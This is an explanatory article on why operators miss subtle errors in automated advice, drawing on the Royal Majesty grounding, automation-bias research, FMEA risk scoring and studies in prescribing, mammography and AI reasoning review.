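# Subtle errors in automated advice: why operators miss them and how to make them noticeable

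## Automated advice and the person who checks it

A decision aid is a system that recommends, flags, ranks or drafts something and leaves the decision to a person. Examples include software that marks suspicious patches on X-rays and programs that draft customer replies for employees to send. The operator is the person who receives the advice and may accept, change or reject it. Organisations that use decision aids usually count on the operator to stop wrong outputs. How well that works depends a good deal on what the wrong outputs look like, because some are obviously absurd while others pass for good advice, sometimes for a long time.

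### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The next night it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The sequence and times here come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

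A GPS receiver supplied the ship's position to an autopilot, which steered along a programmed track and drew that track on a radar map. At 12:52, less than an hour out of port, the receiver lost the satellite signal for about 17 minutes. At about 13:12 it lost the signal for good because the antenna cable had pulled apart at its connector. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, as the cruise line had configured it to do, and estimated the position from the last known one and the ship's speed and heading. Those estimates did not account for the effects of wind and sea. A steady wind from the east-northeast slowly pushed the ship to the west-southwest while the position on the screen stayed on the planned track. The error grew by an average of about half a mile an hour over the 33 hours before the grounding, with no sudden jump for anyone to notice.

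The receiver signalled the change with a one-second chirp and two small abbreviations, SOL and DR, on its own display, which was in the chart room behind the officers' console. It also marked its data as invalid, but STN Atlas, the autopilot's manufacturer, had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The autopilot had a loud alarm for any GPS position more than 200 metres from its own estimate. Without the satellite signal, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost perfectly and the alarm did not sound.

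On the evening of 10 June the chief officer picked up a radar target about when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The NTSB thinks it was probably another buoy, about 15 miles away, which marked a wreck. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it, but he told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy. From about 20:30, under the next watch, the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the traffic lanes are normally too far away to see. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A lookout then reported blue and white water dead ahead. The ship grounded at 22:25. The master did not have the GPS compared with the Loran-C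 until after the grounding. The Loran-C, a separate receiver that used radio stations on land, showed the correct position.

The same crew knew what a plain GPS failure looked like, and called it "chopping". When something blocked or disturbed the satellite signal for a few minutes, the radar map jumped about the screen and the loud alarm usually went off. The officers had worked out a drill for this: they changed the steering mode before acknowledging the alarm, so that the autopilot would not use the bad positions. STN Atlas's designers had also prepared for plain failures. They expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks or repeat one frozen position, and the autopilot would have alerted the crew to either. Nobody had prepared for wrong positions that moved at a sensible speed and lay exactly on the route.

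### Coarse errors and subtle errors

Chopping is a coarse error: a wrong output that a competent operator notices from the output itself, with little effort. The dead-reckoned track is a subtle error, meaning a wrong output that resembles correct advice and shows only when the operator compares it with other information or redoes the work. A check is whatever the operator does to find out whether a piece of advice is right. It may be a glance, a second instrument or a full recalculation. (The ship stretches the definition of a decision aid a little, since the autopilot also steered. But the map on the screen was advice in the ordinary sense. It gave the officer a position, and he had to decide whether to believe it.)

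Whether an error is subtle depends on the operator and the information at hand as well as on the output. On the evening of the grounding, the crews of two fishing boats noticed a large cruise ship where such ships did not usually go, and one of them tried to raise it by radio at 20:42. They noticed this without access to the ship's radar map. The second officer had the map in front of him, with one radar set to a range of 6 miles, and the wrong position looked fine to him. Had he set the radar to 12 miles, Nantucket would have appeared on it and the picture would no longer have matched the map, making the same faulty position much easier to notice.

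Whether operators notice an error depends as much on their knowledge as on their instruments. If a program drafts a prescription with ten times the usual dose, a pharmacist who handles the drug every week will see the mistake at once, but a temporary clerk who types up the label will miss it. Rating an error as coarse or subtle therefore requires specifying who will check the advice and what they will have in front of them.

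How noticeable an error is also differs from how harmful or frequent it is. In the open ocean on the first night, the drift was harmless. A day later the same drift put the ship among some of the most dangerous shoals on the US coast, but the screen looked no different. Chopping had happened often enough for the crew to have a name for it, while nothing in the record suggests they had ever experienced a long, silent spell of dead reckoning. A risk register that combines harm, frequency and noticeability into one score would probably have put chopping near the top, because people complained about it. In February 1995 the cruise line moved the GPS antenna to cure the chopping. The cable then ran openly across the roof of the bridge, where crew members could trip over it, though the NTSB could not establish what pulled it loose.

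### The four outcomes of a check

Advice is right or wrong, and the operator challenges it or accepts it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Operator challenges the advice | Operator accepts the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong | Catch | Miss: the error gets through |
| Advice is right | False challenge | Correct acceptance |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the operator challenges. It counts only wrong outputs because, when errors are rare, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well an operator catches them. Suppose 20 outputs in 1,000 are wrong. An operator who accepts everything ends up with the right answer 98 per cent of the time but has a catch rate of zero.

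A catch rate alone can mislead as well. An operator who objects to every output catches all the errors and is useless, since somebody then has to redo all the work. Two different things lie behind the four outcomes. Discrimination is how well an operator tells wrong advice from right, whatever their readiness to object. The criterion is how much suspicion an operator needs before challenging the advice. A stern memo about vigilance may lower the criterion, and then both catches and false challenges go up. To get more catches without more false challenges, the operator has to discriminate better, and that usually takes better information or more time. (Discrimination has a standard measure, written d′, which a later section calculates.)

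The Royal Majesty had both problems. The master required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plot agreed with the screen whether the GPS was right or wrong. As a test of the GPS position, the plot had no discrimination, and more suspicion from the officers could not have made it work. The autopilot's alarm had the same defect once both of its inputs came from the same compass and speed log.

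The red lights and the missing buoy did distinguish "on track" from "off track". The second officer therefore had usable evidence, but his criterion for "off track" was so high that the evidence did not meet it. He later testified that perhaps the radar had not reflected the buoy.

A comparison with the Loran-C would have distinguished a correct position from a wrong one very well. The chief officer said that he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. His account is hard to reconcile with the ship's later position, because by 19:20 it was probably passing a buoy about 15 miles from the one he expected. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two receivers. Written procedures and operators' accounts of what they do may therefore not show whether a check is actually being done.

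### Automation bias and complacency

The NTSB's report cited a 1993 paper by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh on what they called automation-induced complacency, which is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually been right. STN Atlas also warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that never failed. The GPS on the Royal Majesty had been dependable for about three and a half years, and the NTSB suggested that the officers may have come to think a second source of position unnecessary. Checking a reliable device less often is not foolish in itself, since attention is limited and most checks find nothing. But the habit persists after the device becomes unreliable if nothing in its output shows the change.

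Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The idea grew out of aviation research in the 1990s, much of it at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) described cockpits in which computers already worked out fuel-efficient routes, diagnosed malfunctions and recommended decisions. In *Automation Bias*, a later study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots of highly automated aircraft flew scenarios designed to include opportunities to go wrong by trusting the automation. The study described the bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, and people keep this one because trusting the computer works quite well most of the time.

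This research sorts operators' mistakes into two groups. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as the chief officer did when he took the radar target for the entrance buoy because the map showed the buoy there. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no prompt. The officers read coordinates off the GPS receiver every hour, but no loud alarm sounded and they took no notice of the SOL and DR on the same display. Both kinds of error fit the table of four outcomes if silence counts as advice. When an aid is meant to flag problems, its silence implies that nothing is wrong, which can be false.

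*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a study from the same line of research, gave people identical events with and without an automated aid. It found that omission errors came from having the aid, rather than from plain inattention that would have caused people to miss the same events without it. But people with the aid also did modestly better on the events where it made no error, so removing it would lose that improvement.

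For years researchers treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single explanation based on attention. In their account, complacency appears under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The Royal Majesty does not fit that condition well, because the night was clear and the sea calm, and STN Atlas had worried about an officer with too little to do. In both situations the officer's attention is away from the aid, but lightening the workload may not reduce complacency much.

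It is still useful to distinguish automation bias from complacency, because they involve different failures of the aid. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. An aid that drafts or recommends mostly exposes its operator to incorrect advice, while one that flags mostly exposes its operator to missing advice. The vocabulary is also used outside aviation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies it to people who rely too much on AI systems, with harms that range from false legal accusations to deaths.

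### The order of the work

Anyone setting up or judging a check does best to start by listing the ways the aid can be wrong and rating how noticeable each error would be to the people who will do the checking. On the Royal Majesty, chopping would have been rated the most noticeable and silent dead reckoning the least. The next step is to estimate how many errors of each kind get past the operator. The hourly plot would not have caught any of the errors from silent dead reckoning.

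It makes sense to choose aids to checking, such as explanations, signals of uncertainty or a second source, only after that, because each helps with some errors but not others. After the accident, the NTSB recommended systems that compare several independent position receivers and alert the crew when they disagree, and alarms that keep sounding until somebody silences them. The chosen aids then need to be tested with known errors. On a ship, somebody could unplug the antenna in safe water and time how long the bridge crew takes to notice.

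Monitoring is the last step, and it does not stop, because an aid that was reliable when tested may not stay reliable. On the Royal Majesty, an automatic recorder on the wall at the back of the bridge logged course and speed from the GPS. From 13:12 on 9 June until after the ship reached Boston, the recorder showed courses that alternated between 197° and 000° and a constant speed of 12.7 knots, while the ship was steering about 336°.

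## Rating how noticeable each kind of wrong output is

The rating begins with a list of the wrong outputs an aid could produce. A good way to make this list is to follow the aid's work from the data it receives to what appears on the operator's screen, and to ask at each step what could be wrong, missing, out of date or attached to the wrong person. Complaints and incident reports are a poor starting point because they mostly contain errors that somebody noticed. The entries also need to be specific. "Wrong dose" is too broad for a program that drafts prescriptions, because a dose that is wrong by a factor of ten and one that is wrong by a fifth are not equally easy for a pharmacist to notice.

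### Three grades

An error's grade depends on the least an operator has to do to notice it. Coarse errors are visible in the output itself. Subtle errors fall into two grades. Those in the first become visible when the operator compares the output with a source at hand, such as a patient's record. Those in the second stay hidden until somebody redoes the work or sees the outcome.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a child weighs 20 kg and the correct dose of a drug is 15 mg per kilogram, or 300 mg. A draft with ten times the dose has 3,000 mg on it, which would be right for a patient of 200 kg, and a pharmacist who knows the drug will object on sight. A draft that is 20 per cent too high has 360 mg on it, the right dose for a child of 24 kg. Nothing about that number is odd, so the pharmacist has to look up the weight and do the multiplication. A short list for such an aid, also invented,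 might look like this:

| Wrong output | What reveals it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high | The number itself | Visible in the output |
| Dose 20 per cent too high | The child's weight and the dose per kilogram | Visible on comparison |
| A regular medicine missing from the draft | The previous prescription | Visible on comparison |
| Dose worked out correctly from a wrong weight in the record | Weighing the child again | Visible on redoing the work |
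| The usual drug for a diagnosis that is wrong | A new examination, or the course of the illness | Visible on redoing the work or waiting |

The wrong weight in the record misleads the pharmacist in the same way that the hourly plot misled the crew of the Royal Majesty. The pharmacist compares the dose with the record, and the two agree because both contain the same mistake. It therefore helps to note, for each entry, which source would reveal the error and whether the aid also used that source. A source that takes ten minutes to open is not "at hand" when the operator has one minute for each draft.

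A citation in a court filing can pass one check, such as whether the case exists, and fail another, such as whether the case supports the point it is cited for. In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales gave judgment on the filings in *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a claim for damages. The claimant had done legal research with publicly available AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The filings contained 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. Many of the others were real cases that did not contain the quotations attributed to them or did not support the point they were cited for.

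An invented case is a subtle error because it usually looks normal, but a search of a law database exposes it in less than a minute. That search won't expose a false quotation from a real case, so somebody has to open the judgment and look for the words. If the advice misstates only the legal point the case supports, somebody has to read the judgment and decide what it stands for, which comes close to redoing the research. A law firm that checks only whether cited cases exist will catch invented cases but let misused ones through, perhaps with more confidence than before.

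### Size, rules and fluency

A larger deviation is usually easier to notice, as with the two doses, but the measure of size has to match what the operator cares about. In radiotherapy, software now outlines organs on scans so that planners can aim the radiation. Developers often score an outline by its overlap with an expert's, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) shows outlines of the duodenum and small bowel that scored only 0.61 but that clinicians accepted, because the two organs have the same dose limits and confusing them made no difference. It also cites outlines that scored above 0.90 but that several observers agreed were unacceptable, so ranking these errors by overlap would put them in the wrong order.

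An error that breaks a rule is easier to notice than its size would suggest, provided the operator knows the rule. A discharge date before the admission date is obviously wrong even if it is off by only one day. Internal contradictions are similarly noticeable, because the output contains both of the conflicting statements. Designers can therefore make an error easier to notice by having the aid print information that the error will contradict. If a draft prescription shows "360 mg (15 mg/kg, 20 kg)", the pharmacist can see without opening the record that the dose is 20 per cent too high, because 15 mg/kg for a 20 kg patient is 300 mg.

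Fluent wording makes errors harder to notice. Older machine translation systems, which relied on statistics about short phrases, often produced clumsy sentences, which gave the person correcting them a reason to look closely. The neural systems that replaced them from about 2016 produce smooth sentences even where they get the meaning wrong. In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on post-editing by student translators* (2019), Masaru Yamada found that students corrected a smaller share of the errors in neural output than students in his earlier experiment had in statistical output. He attributed this to the neural errors being similar to those of human translators.

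The participants were students, not professionals, and the comparison is between two experiments several years apart, so it is suggestive at best. A lower catch rate also doesn't necessarily mean a worse final text. In an invented example, a clumsy system makes 100 errors and the post-editor catches 80 per cent, leaving 20. A fluent system makes 40 and the post-editor catches 60 per cent, leaving 16. The fluent system leaves slightly fewer errors, but a later reader is also likely to miss them.

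### Left-out steps, contradictions and invented details

Many current aids show their reasoning as well as their answer, which gives the operator more text to check and more places for an error. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how often readers notice different faults in such reasoning. They took 400 scenarios from a collection of moral situations, each a picture with a short description. For each scenario, an AI model wrote step-by-step reasoning that ended in a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning unchanged, and in the rest they removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added a detail not in the picture or description. An AI model and two human annotators checked that each edit had introduced the intended fault and, in nearly all cases, no other.

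Each of 800 US crowd workers then saw one example and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments. Half of the verdicts matched the label in the collection and half did not. The table shows the percentage of workers who flagged an error.

| Reasoning | All readers | Verdict matched the label | Verdict did not match |
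|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5 | 4 | 27 |
| Left-out step | 39.4 | 31 | 48 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 55 | 82 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 51 | 78 |

The faults fit the three grades fairly well. A reader can see a contradiction in the text alone. Noticing an invented detail requires comparing the text with the picture, which was right beside it, and that may be why readers flagged invented details almost as often as contradictions. To notice a missing step, a reader has to work out what the argument needed, which means redoing part of it. But the grades don't measure how often readers catch a fault. Nearly a third of readers missed the contradictions, even though everything they needed was in front of them. The next section covers the causes of such misses.

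The 39.4 per cent overstates how noticeable left-out steps were, because readers also flagged 15.5 per cent of the clean reasoning. Removing a step raised the flag rate by only about 24 percentage points. Readers flagged left-out steps more often when the verdict was wrong by the collection's label (48 per cent) than when it matched the label (31 per cent), but they also flagged far more of the clean reasoning when the verdict was wrong. Removing a step raised the flag rate by 27 points when the verdict matched and by 21 when it did not. For left-out steps, then, a verdict that readers disliked seems to have made them more willing to flag reasoning without making them better at telling whether a step was missing.

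Park and colleagues also tested tone by rewording the reasoning with hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", with neutral words, or with confident phrases such as "without doubt". Readers flagged errors in 50.4 per cent of the hedged versions, 47.0 per cent of the neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of the confident ones, while their trust and agreement hardly changed. These averages appear to include the clean reasoning, since the three faulty kinds alone average about 58 per cent, so part of the drop may come from readers flagging fewer errors where there were none. Confident wording is still a reason to rate an error as harder to notice, and its effect was largest for left-out steps.

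Left-out steps were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined unedited reasoning from six AI models. They reported left-out steps in roughly 56 to 68 per cent of this reasoning, but that figure is probably a percentage of the faults, because in a follow-up test they found errors of any kind in only 23 per cent of one model's reasoning. Operators who check such reasoning will therefore encounter the least noticeable fault most often.

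The six AI models that Park and colleagues used as checkers also missed left-out steps more often than contradictions. They caught between 30 and 68 per cent of left-out steps and between 70 and 94 per cent of contradictions. Prompting the checker to look for left-out steps raised the catch rate to 90 per cent, but the checker then flagged half of the reasoning that had no errors.

These percentages may well not hold in a hospital or a law firm. The readers were crowd workers who each saw one example and had no stake in the answer. They were judging moral questions, where one reader may think a step is missing and another may find it too obvious to state. They were also asked outright whether there was an error, which doesn't normally happen at work. The order of the faults is more likely to hold elsewhere than the percentages, because it follows from what a reader needs in order to notice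 each fault.

### Silence and wrong advice

An aid can leave out a step, but it can also produce no output at all. How noticeable that is depends on what the operator expects to see. Wickens and colleagues (2015) tested this in a simulation of an environmental control system that sometimes developed faults. In the first several trials, an aid diagnosed every fault correctly, and the people who had it worked faster, were more accurate and had a lower workload than a control group without it. The aid then failed unexpectedly, giving one group no advice and another group wrong advice.

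Both failures made diagnoses slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, while losing the aid mostly slowed people down. This is probably because operators can see when advice is missing and know they have work to do, whereas wrong advice looks like a finished answer.

That holds only where the operator expects advice. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which 23 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check everything against tank levels, flow rates and a graph of recent readings, and the experimenters had warned all of them that the aid might fail. During the main session, it raised no alarm for two of the 14 faults and misdiagnosed the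 last one.

Of the students who had never seen the aid fail, 80 per cent missed the first silent fault. The alarm stayed silent, just as it does when the system is healthy, so nothing looked wrong. Of the students who had met two silent failures in training, 18 per cent missed the first fault. A single experience made the error much easier to notice, and only 22 per cent of the first group missed the second silent fault.

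The wrong diagnosis was another matter. 74 per cent of the students followed it, and those who had trained on silent failures did no better than the rest. A fifth of those who followed it had looked up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. So even an error that is visible on comparison can get past an operator who makes the comparison. (With 23 students the percentages are rough, since each student is worth about 4 points, or around 10 within a group.)

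The list therefore needs at least two entries for cases where an aid wrongly gives no output. If the aid leaves a field blank where the operator always finds a recommendation, the error is visible in the output. If it fails to flag a suspicious scan, and most scans carry no flag, someone has to read the scan independently to find the error.

False alarms and missed alarms are also worth rating separately for the same aid. Earlier studies found that the two affect operators differently, but one type of error was often easier to notice than the other. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made them equally noticeable in a drone-monitoring task with 68 participants. Trust then fell by a similar amount whichever error the aid tended to make, but behaviour still differed. Participants acted on alarms more readily when the aid mostly missed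 collisions, and they were more willing to take no action when the aid was silent if it mostly raised false alarms. An operator who sees many false alarms may therefore come to doubt the alarms but still assume that nothing is wrong when the aid is silent.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers use a standard method called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to turn such a list into priorities. A team maps a process step by step and writes down the ways each step can fail, which are called failure modes. It then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and detectability. Severity is how bad the effect would be if nobody caught the failure. Occurrence is how likely the failure is. Detectability is how likely the failure is to go unnoticed, so a 10, confusingly, means the failure is very hard to detect. The team multiplies the three scores into a risk priority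 number and works on the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

Radiotherapy clinics often use the method, mostly with the scales from TG-100, a 2016 report by Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM). AAPM's *FMEA Guide* reproduces those scales for teams new to the method. TG-100 is useful here because it ties each detectability score to a percentage. A failure that goes undetected 1 per cent of the time scores 4, one at 2 per cent scores 5, one at 5 per cent scores 6 and one at 15 per cent scores 8. Anything above 20 per cent scores 10.

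In this worked example of the two dose errors, the percentages and severity scores are invented, and the other scores follow TG-100's scales. Suppose each error appears in 0.5 per cent of drafts, or 50 in every 10,000, which scores 6 for occurrence.

| | Dose ten times too high | Dose 20 per cent too high |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 9 | 5 |
| Occurrence | 6 (50 in 10,000 drafts) | 6 (50 in 10,000 drafts) |
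| Detectability | 5 (2 per cent missed) | 10 (60 per cent missed) |
| Risk priority number | 270 | 300 |
| Errors that get through, per 10,000 drafts | 1 | 30 |

The risk priority numbers are nearly equal, and their order reverses if someone on the team gives the smaller overdose a 4 for severity. But the situations are very different, because in every 10,000 drafts, one very dangerous error gets through in the first and 30 milder ones get through in the second. The first might need a hard limit in the software, and the second might need a display that puts the child's weight next to the dose.

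The trouble comes from multiplying ranks as if they were quantities. When the detectability score doubles from 5 to 10, the share of errors missed rises thirtyfold, from 2 per cent to 60. The scale also gives its top score of 10 to both 30 and 60 per cent missed. A new check that halves the misses for the 20 per cent overdose would therefore cut the errors that get through from 30 to 15 but leave the risk priority number at 300. A check that halves the misses for the tenfold overdose, from 2 per cent to 1, would lower the number from 270 to 216, although it would stop only one extra error in 20,000 drafts.

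This matters especially for AI advice, because so many of its errors are at the top of the scale. Readers in the experiment by Park and colleagues missed 31 per cent of contradictions and 61 per cent of left-out steps, and both would score 10 on TG-100's scale. The same limit would have applied to *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, which assessed software for planning radiotherapy. It estimated that added checks would leave 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the previously undetected failures still undetected, depending on the check, and converted the results back into scores. A failure that people had missed 60 per cent of the time would still score 10 after a check that halved the misses to 30 per cent.

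Very different failures can also have nearly the same product. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, compared their own clinic's records with published consensus scores for wrongly drawn outlines. The consensus scores were about 5 for detectability, 6 for occurrence and 6.2 for severity, which multiply to 186. The clinic's records gave 10, 10 and about 2, which multiply to 200. The two sets of scores describe different problems, because the clinic had recorded every flaw, including a missing slice of an outline far from the radiation, while the consensus concerned flaws that could harm a patient. To avoid this mismatch, Kim and colleagues suggest setting the severity beforehand in the definition of the failure.

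Borrowing scores from elsewhere is risky for the same reason. On the scale in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (2026), a detection score of 7 means that people often discover the failure only after a near miss or once the danger has arisen, whereas on TG-100's scale it means that the failure goes undetected about 10 per cent of the time. Even within radiotherapy, the definitions vary so much that *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025) lists the scores from the studies it covers but warns readers not to analyse them.

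FMEA is still useful, though the process map and the argument over each entry are probably worth more than the final number. It is safer to leave severity in its own column and multiply only real percentages, because their product is a real rate. If an error occurs in 0.5 per cent of drafts and operators miss it 60 per cent of the time, it gets through in 0.3 per cent of drafts. The grade belongs in another column, since the team can use it to see what kind of help the operator would need.

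The percentages often begin as guesses. The published consensus was that dose calculation errors occur in about 0.15 per cent of plans and go undetected about 2 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues estimated 0.5 and 6 per cent, respectively, from their clinic's records. With only ten recorded catches in 2,358 chart checks, they regarded the difference in occurrence as real but could not rule out chance for the difference in detection.

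People who rate an error already know it is one, so it looks more obvious to them than it will to an operator in the middle of a shift. A team can test its ratings with planted errors, which are wrong outputs inserted on purpose. In one study that Baroudi and colleagues describe, doctors who reviewed treatment plans together missed 45 per cent of the simulated errors. A team that had rated those errors 5 for detectability would have expected the doctors to miss about 2 per cent.

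## Why operators miss subtle errors

Fatigue or carelessness may explain why the doctors missed so many simulated errors in treatment plans, but experiments with decision aids also point to other reasons, which call for different remedies. Operators may not check for errors because the aid seems to have checked already. Those who do check may interpret the evidence differently after seeing the advice. When an aid only flags problems, operators may take the absence of a flag to mean that there are none. Errors that go unnoticed also don't reduce operators' trust in the aid, so they check later advice no more closely.

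### The aid replaces the operator's own search

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient came with a short history and a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was clearly unsafe for them. For three patients, the students had no aid and knew it. For another three, an aid raised an alert when they entered the unsafe medicine. For the remaining three, the aid raised no alert for the unsafe medicine and a false alert for a safe one.

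The students could open a standard drug reference at any time. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double check with the reference. The table shows the percentage of cases in which students made each kind of error.

| | No aid | Correct aid | Wrong aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe medicine | 49.1 | 8.3 | 77.8 |
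| Left out the safe medicine | 7.4 | 5.3 | 64.3 |

Without an aid, the students missed about half of the unsafe medicines, so the errors were hard to catch at their stage of training. Correct alerts prevented most of those misses. When the aid was wrong, students missed almost 29 percentage points more than with no aid, even though they could open the drug reference just as easily. A pharmacist had rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

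The silence may not explain the whole increase. Every patient had exactly one unsafe medicine, and a student who had just dealt with a false alert may have thought they had already found it.

Work pressure doesn't seem to explain the result. When the aid was wrong, students missed 79 per cent of the unsafe medicines in the simpler cases and 75 per cent in the more complex ones, and interrupting them with a dose calculation made no measurable difference. Parasuraman and Manzey tie complacency to several tasks competing for attention, but these students mostly had one task and plenty of time. Lyell and colleagues caution that the complex cases may not have been hard enough to matter, since students with no aid did about equally well on both kinds.

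In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) found that the students spent less time viewing the drug reference when they had an aid. When the aid was wrong, less viewing was associated with more errors. This is only a correlation, and weaker students may both check less and make more mistakes. But it fits the simplest reading of the table, which is that students let the alerts replace some of their own search for unsafe medicines.

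Operators would catch more errors if they searched more, but they would still miss some. The 2017 paper cites human-factors experiments in which some people looked up all the information they needed and still followed wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Some of Bahner's engineering students did the same. An auditor can therefore use a log of the pages an operator opened to prove that a check was skipped, but the log is only weak evidence that one was done.

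Some of the prescribing students did use the reference well. When they overrode a false alert, they often cited the reference as their reason, and one wrote that it listed no interaction. Others overrode correct alerts because the medicine was the "patient usual dose". The students had trouble telling whether the aid was right or wrong.

### The advice shifts the operator's judgement

The evidence needed to read a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, is in the image rather than in a reference book, so a reader who follows wrong advice has probably still looked in the right place. Mammograms are therefore good for studying how advice affects judgement once the search is over.

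In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. Twelve of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

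When the suggestions were correct, the least and most experienced readers were within 3 points of each other in accuracy. A hospital that judged them only on those images would miss that the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating when the suggestion was wrong. Even the most experienced readers, though, were wrong more often than right in those cases.

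The drops of 60 and 37 points probably overstate the harm, because they compare wrong advice with right advice, and right advice may have raised the first figure in each pair. The error rate of 12 in 40 is also much higher than most buyers would accept, which could affect the result in either direction. Readers who noticed several bad suggestions had good reason to distrust the rest. In daily use, errors are rarer, and people tend to miss rare things. But no patient's treatment depended on these ratings, and people may defer more readily when nothing is at stake. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments like this one as signals that need confirming.

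A plausible explanation is that operators treat a suggestion like a colleague's opinion. A radiologist who hesitates between two neighbouring ratings has to choose one, and the suggestion decides which. This is sensible for any single image, but radiologists are also least likely to resist a wrong suggestion when they are hesitating. The same effect could lead operators to look at evidence of an error without recognising it. Someone who already has a diagnosis in mind can interpret each new reading to fit it, especially if no single reading rules it out.

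If this is right, giving operators more time or better access to sources will do little to help them catch errors of judgement. They already have the evidence, but the advice has changed how much of it they think they need before they object.

### Silence reassures

Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms was in use well before current AI. One such tool, R2 ImageChecker, placed about two marks on the average case in an early evaluation. Few women who attend screening have cancer, so nearly all of those marks would be false alarms. Readers learn to dismiss most marks, but they learn something different from films with no marks.

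In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 film readers from British screening centres 60 cases with the CAD tool's output and asked them to decide whether to call each woman back for further tests. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the researchers had chosen the set so that the tool missed 20 of them, marking only the wrong places in 11 and nothing in 9. All the readers had used the tool in an earlier trial, where it missed roughly 30 per cent of the cancers, and nobody told them it would do worse this time.

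The readers called back 52 per cent of the women with cancer, compared with an average of 76 per cent with the tool in the earlier trial. The cases might have been too hard, so the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same films without the tool. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| Cases | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place (10) | 81 | 90 |
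| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53 | 66 |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21 | 46 |
| Healthy, with marks (12) | 92 | 87 |
| Healthy, no marks (18) | 94 | 88 |

The cases were hard, and after consulting six experienced readers, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on film. Even with those six excluded, readers with the tool still called back fewer of the unmarked cancers (33 per cent) than readers without it (54 per cent).

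On films with no marks, readers with the tool called back fewer women with cancer than readers without it, but they also called back fewer healthy women, about 6 per cent against 12. This suggests a change of criterion, with readers wanting more evidence before they called anyone back when a film had no marks. That spared some healthy women further tests but also led readers to miss cancers.

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the misses. Readers may have cut short their search of an unmarked film, much as the prescribing students did with the drug reference. Or they may have found something ambiguous and then decided it was harmless because the tool had not marked it. The tool's makers designed it to draw attention to areas that a reader might overlook, and left the reader to decide what those areas meant. They did not intend readers to treat the lack of a mark as evidence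 that an area was harmless.

The instructions did not prevent either problem. Readers were supposed to study the films in the normal way before looking at the printout with the marks. But they could still revise their first impressions afterward, and the researchers had no record of what each reader thought before seeing the marks.

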